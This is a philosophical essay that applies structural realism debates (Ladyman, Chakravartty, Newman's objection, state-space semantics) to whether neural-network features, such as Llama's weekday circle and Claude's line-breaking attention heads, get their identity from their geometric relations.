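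The second premise is that many different sets of dictionary entries can describe the same shape. Ladyman made a similar argument about particles. Quantum mechanics lets us treat them as individuals or not, and he concluded that realists should not commit themselves to things whose status is so ambiguous. By the same reasoning, if two different pairs of axes describe a circle equally well, we have no reason to treat either pair as the real one. This is a strong argument against treating the entries as basic. But it does not show that relations among entries are more basic, because the circle is a set of activations, not a relation among entries. On the definition that Engels and colleagues use, the circle can be a single feature.

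Finally, a position on a shape can explain behavior that individual features do not. In Claude, one comparison can be described by how one curve twists relative to another, instead of by a long table of matches between features. This is the best support for the causal claim because the model's attention heads carry out the comparison.

None of these premises implies that a feature's relations make it the feature it is. That conclusion requires a further premise, that a feature is nothing more than its role in the computation. Sydney Shoemaker held a similar view about physical properties, that a property is what it is because of the causal powers it gives to things. Chakravartty argues that this view does not make relations more basic than properties, because a causal power usually belongs to the thing itself, whether or not the thing is interacting with anything. Dry salt, for example, still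 has the power to dissolve in water.

This reply is less convincing for features. A direction's effect depends on the weights of the next layer, so a feature's vector alone does not determine its role. But only some of the relations that make up this role are with other features, and the rest are with inputs, weights and outputs.

### Relations need something to relate

Chakravartty, Stathis Psillos and others have criticized the eliminative view, arguing that relations cannot exist without things that stand in them. An angle, for example, is always between two things.

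Ladyman and Don Ross reply that the things usually turn out to be structures themselves. An atom is an arrangement of particles, and perhaps the particles are structures too, and so on without end. Frigg and Votsis note that this reply works only if nature has no bottom level. Neural networks have a bottom level, at least for explaining their computations. A feature is a pattern across neurons, and each neuron's activity is a number that a computer stores and multiplies.

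Steven French and Décio Krause accept that objects exist but deny that all of them are individuals. In their system, some objects can be indistinguishable without being identical, and there is no way to state that such an object is or isn't the same as another. This fits the points on an evenly filled circle, since none of them has a special role in the network, but not the features for French, dogs and dates, which have different causes and effects.

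On the moderate view, relations need relata, the things they relate. Chakravartty objects that if the relata have no properties of their own, there is nothing to stand in a relation, and if they do, those properties may give them their identity.

Feature vectors clearly have one property of their own, their length. In the toy networks, length distinguished the features that a network represented from those it dropped. But many features can have the same length, so length does not tell them apart. The dilemma is less damaging here than it is meant to be, because a feature can have a property of its own while something else makes it the French feature.

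The eliminative view has little to recommend it for neural networks. One can hold that angles matter without denying that there are vectors.

### The same feature in another arrangement

Researchers easily identified the same features in different arrangements. The order of independent features varies between training runs, and the twelve features in a cycle changed their arrangement as the network gained dimensions. If the arrangement made a feature what it is, a different arrangement would mean a different feature.

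A defender of the identity claim can reply that the experimenters stipulated which feature was which when they numbered the inputs. The experiment therefore assumes the ordinary view of identity, so it cannot refute the identity claim.

This point is fair but limited, and the ordinary view, which identifies classes by their inputs and outputs, also has better results. It lets us predict what class 3 will do in a new network. If we identified classes by their angles instead, two classifiers that do the same job equally well might have no classes in common.

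The defender could instead argue that the features get their identity from relations in the data, since the twelve features kept the same pattern of joint activity in every network even though their angles changed. This argument gives up the claim about geometry, and it fails for independent features. If the features are independent and equally common, every pair has the same statistical relation, so these relations can't distinguish the features.

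### Telling Monday from Tuesday

Symmetry creates a similar problem within a single network. The corners of the triangle of French, dog and date were interchangeable, and larger regular figures allow more rearrangements. If the seven days of the week form a regular heptagon in calendar order, 14 assignments of days to corners give the same Gram matrix, because the order can start at any of the seven corners and run in either direction. If the days form a regular simplex, all 5,040 possible assignments give the same Gram matrix.

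The same problem arises for electrons. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which they share all their properties and the only relevant relation between them is that their spins are opposite. Simon Saunders argues that this relation is enough to make them two, because no electron has a spin opposite to its own. The same argument works for an antipodal pair of features. No nonzero vector points in the opposite direction to itself, so heads and tails must be two features. But the relation determines only how many features there are, not which of them is heads.

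Less regular arrangements can do better. Suppose three features have these cosines:

| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.2 |
| B and C | −0.1 |

We can now identify each feature without its label. For example, A is the only feature with cosines of 0.5 and 0.2. Randall Dipert has argued that the whole world is a structure of this kind, in which relations alone give every position a unique description. The weekday circle in Llama is also somewhat irregular, so the unequal gaps between adjacent days might be enough to identify each day.

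Chakravartty objects that locating a position is different from making its occupant what it is. A seat number identifies a seat in a theater, but it does not make the person in it who they are. The gaps between Monday and the days on either side might locate it in one model, but a second model with slightly different gaps would still have a feature for Monday.

The Monday and Tuesday features differ in which text activates them and which answers they lead to. These links are relations too, so a structuralist can widen the identity claim and say that a feature's identity depends on its relations to inputs, outputs and other features together. The wider claim is plausible, since a direction with no links to any input or output would not represent anything. But it no longer puts the relations *among features* first, because it relies on links that an ordinary list of features already records,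 and a piece of text does not get its identity from activation space.

The number 14 in Llama's calendar arithmetic is a better case for the identity claim. When Llama works out which month comes six months after August, it forms an intermediate state for 14 (August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14), although neither the question nor the answer contains that number. Feucht and colleagues identified the state by copying it into an ordinary sum. It works there because it has the same position on the number circles as the 14 in ordinary sums. But that position stands for 14 because ordinary sums connect it to the output "14". A feature's position can therefore carry its identity from one task to another once links to inputs and outputs have established that identity in some task.

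### Newman's objection

Philosophers in this debate often define a structure as a set of objects with relations among them, where a relation is only a list of the objects that stand in it. Frigg and Votsis give the example of three people of different heights and three books of different prices. "Taller than" and "more expensive than" give the people and the books the same structure, because each relation ranks three things from first to last.

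In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that on this definition any collection has any structure one likes, if it has the right number of members. Seven books can be given the structure of the week by listing seven pairs of books that form a ring and calling the listed relation "next". Any seven states can be arranged in a ring this way, so saying that *some* relation arranges a model's seven weekday states in a ring establishes only that there are seven of them.

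Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had written that we can know nothing about the physical world except its mathematical properties. Russell accepted the point in a letter but said his view had in effect allowed for more than structure.

Claims about the geometry of features can avoid this objection by specifying the relation. For example, researchers can measure whether neighboring days are about 51° apart, and seven random vectors in a large space will almost certainly fail that test. But the objection applies again if researchers can choose the relation after seeing the labels. A linear map can send seven vectors to any seven points if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Such a map can put seven random vectors on a perfect heptagon in calendar order, or in any of the other 359 orders. A map fitted to the names of the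 days is therefore weak evidence for a circle unless it also works on data left out of the fit. Principal component analysis is safer because it chooses a plane without using the names.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 in a form that also applies to links to inputs and outputs. They considered theories that describe observable things in ordinary terms but unobservable things only as standing in some relations to one another. Roughly, such a theory is true whenever it fits the observations and there is the right number of unobservable things. A description of a network could likewise give its inputs and outputs and add only that some internal states, related in some way, connect them. This could be true of any network with the same behavior and enough internal states, so it does not explain how a particular network works.

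The usual remedy is to count only natural or causal relations. Psillos objects that we cannot pick these out if all we know is structure, which is a serious problem for the epistemic view. It is less serious for interpretability researchers because they can inspect the weights and test which relations change the output, though they have to accept that the arrangement alone is not enough.

### State-space semantics

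Philosophers of mind had a version of this dispute in the 1990s. In 1989, Paul Churchland argued that the closer two states are in activation space, the more similar their meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view state-space semantics and criticized it in 1992.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, summarize Fodor and Lepore's objections to the view that each state gets its meaning from its relations to the others. Fodor and Lepore argued that the meaning of every thought would then depend on the meaning of every other thought, which would make communication and language learning impossible. They also asked how anyone could tell whether two networks represent things the same way when their activation spaces have different dimensions.

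The claim about feature identity has the same difficulty. If a feature's identity depends on its exact angle to every other feature, a little more training that moves one feature changes the identity of all the others in the layer.

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that relations determine meaning, but argued that one can compare these relations across networks. They gave both networks the same m inputs and measured the distance between every pair of activations within each network, which produced m(m − 1)/2 distances per network. They then calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly scaling either network's activation space does not change the correlation, and the two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions.

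They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, as if different species had different eyes, and trained five networks on each encoding. Three of the encodings used measurements of light at 12 wavelengths. The fourth only numbered the samples in their existing order, which already grouped them by color.

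Networks trained on the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Across the three light-based encodings, correlations stayed above 0.8, even though distances between inputs in one of these encodings correlated at only about 0.6 with those in the other two. Networks trained on the numbered samples matched the rest less well. This is good evidence that a shared task can produce similar arrangements from different inputs. But every network had learned the same five color names and had only three hidden neurons, which probably limited how much they could differ.

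The method also relies on the inputs to match activations in one network with those in the other. Suppose two models place the days of the week on identical regular heptagons, except that one swaps Monday and Tuesday. The correlation between their distances is still 0.70. If neither model swaps any days, but someone mislabels every day in one model as the day after, the correlation is exactly 1. The mistake can't be detected from the distances, because shifting every label by one corner leaves the distance between each pair of days unchanged.

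Churchland later defended his view using measures of similarity between networks. Fodor and Lepore (1999) replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similar meanings cannot replace identical ones. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which. On the weekday circle, for example, Tuesday is one of the two days closest to Monday, but a model that confuses them will still give the wrong answer.

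This objection is stronger against a theory of meaning than against the comparison of networks. An explanation of one network can apply to another to some degree, and researchers can test how far it does, but they still have to say what kind of similarity they are measuring. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing distances in this way can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that there are many competing measures but no settled account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

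### Relations that a network uses

Two networks can share an arrangement of features that neither uses. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* discusses the idea that brains represent things as maps do, by having states whose relations match relations in the world. The more demanding versions of this idea also require the system to use the match.

Artiga's example is a cell in a cricket's ear that is on when there is ultrasound from a hunting bat and off otherwise. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when it is on. This ratio can be matched to the ratio between the frequencies of ultrasound and ordinary noise. But if a drug raised the firing ratio to 100 while the cell still switched on and off at the right times, the cricket would escape just as often, because it uses the two states but not the relation between them.

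This suggests testing whether a system does worse when the relations among its states match relations in the world less closely, but each state keeps its own link to the world. Artiga notes that even the visual cortex might fail this test. Its neighboring cells respond to neighboring points in the visual field, but perhaps only because short connections save energy. Artiga also says that defenders of structural representation in neural networks, including Churchland, still have to show that their examples pass.

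One could test this for the weekday circle by moving the days to different points and adjusting the weights that read them. If the model performed just as well, the calendar order would be like the cricket's firing ratio. Nobody has reported this experiment. The scrambled number circles that Todd and colleagues trained into Llama are not a clean test, because later layers that only looked up points would also have failed.

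Nicholas Shea sets the stricter condition that some part of the system must respond to the relation itself. Attention heads can meet this condition. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that they make relations between activations usable by calculating inner products. Older recurrent networks, which compress a text into a single state, have no such operation. Mallory also points out that an arrangement can have extra dimensions that no operation uses, and these would not represent anything.

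Claude's line-breaking heads are a clear example, since their attention scores depend on how a count lines up with a width. The order along the curves matters too, because no single twist could line up the counts with the widths if the counts were shuffled along their curve. Something simpler than a curve can also meet the condition. For example, Artiga discusses a possible brain mechanism that marks two properties as belonging to the same object when the neurons for them fire in synchrony.

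The line-breaking heads also show why it is hard to say whether relations or features come first, even in a causal explanation. When the model runs, a head calculates the inner product from two existing vectors, so the relation depends on the vectors. During training, the vectors also depend on the relation, because training adjusts them to give inner products that lower the loss. The heads therefore fit the moderate view of Esfeld and Lam better than a view on which relations come first.
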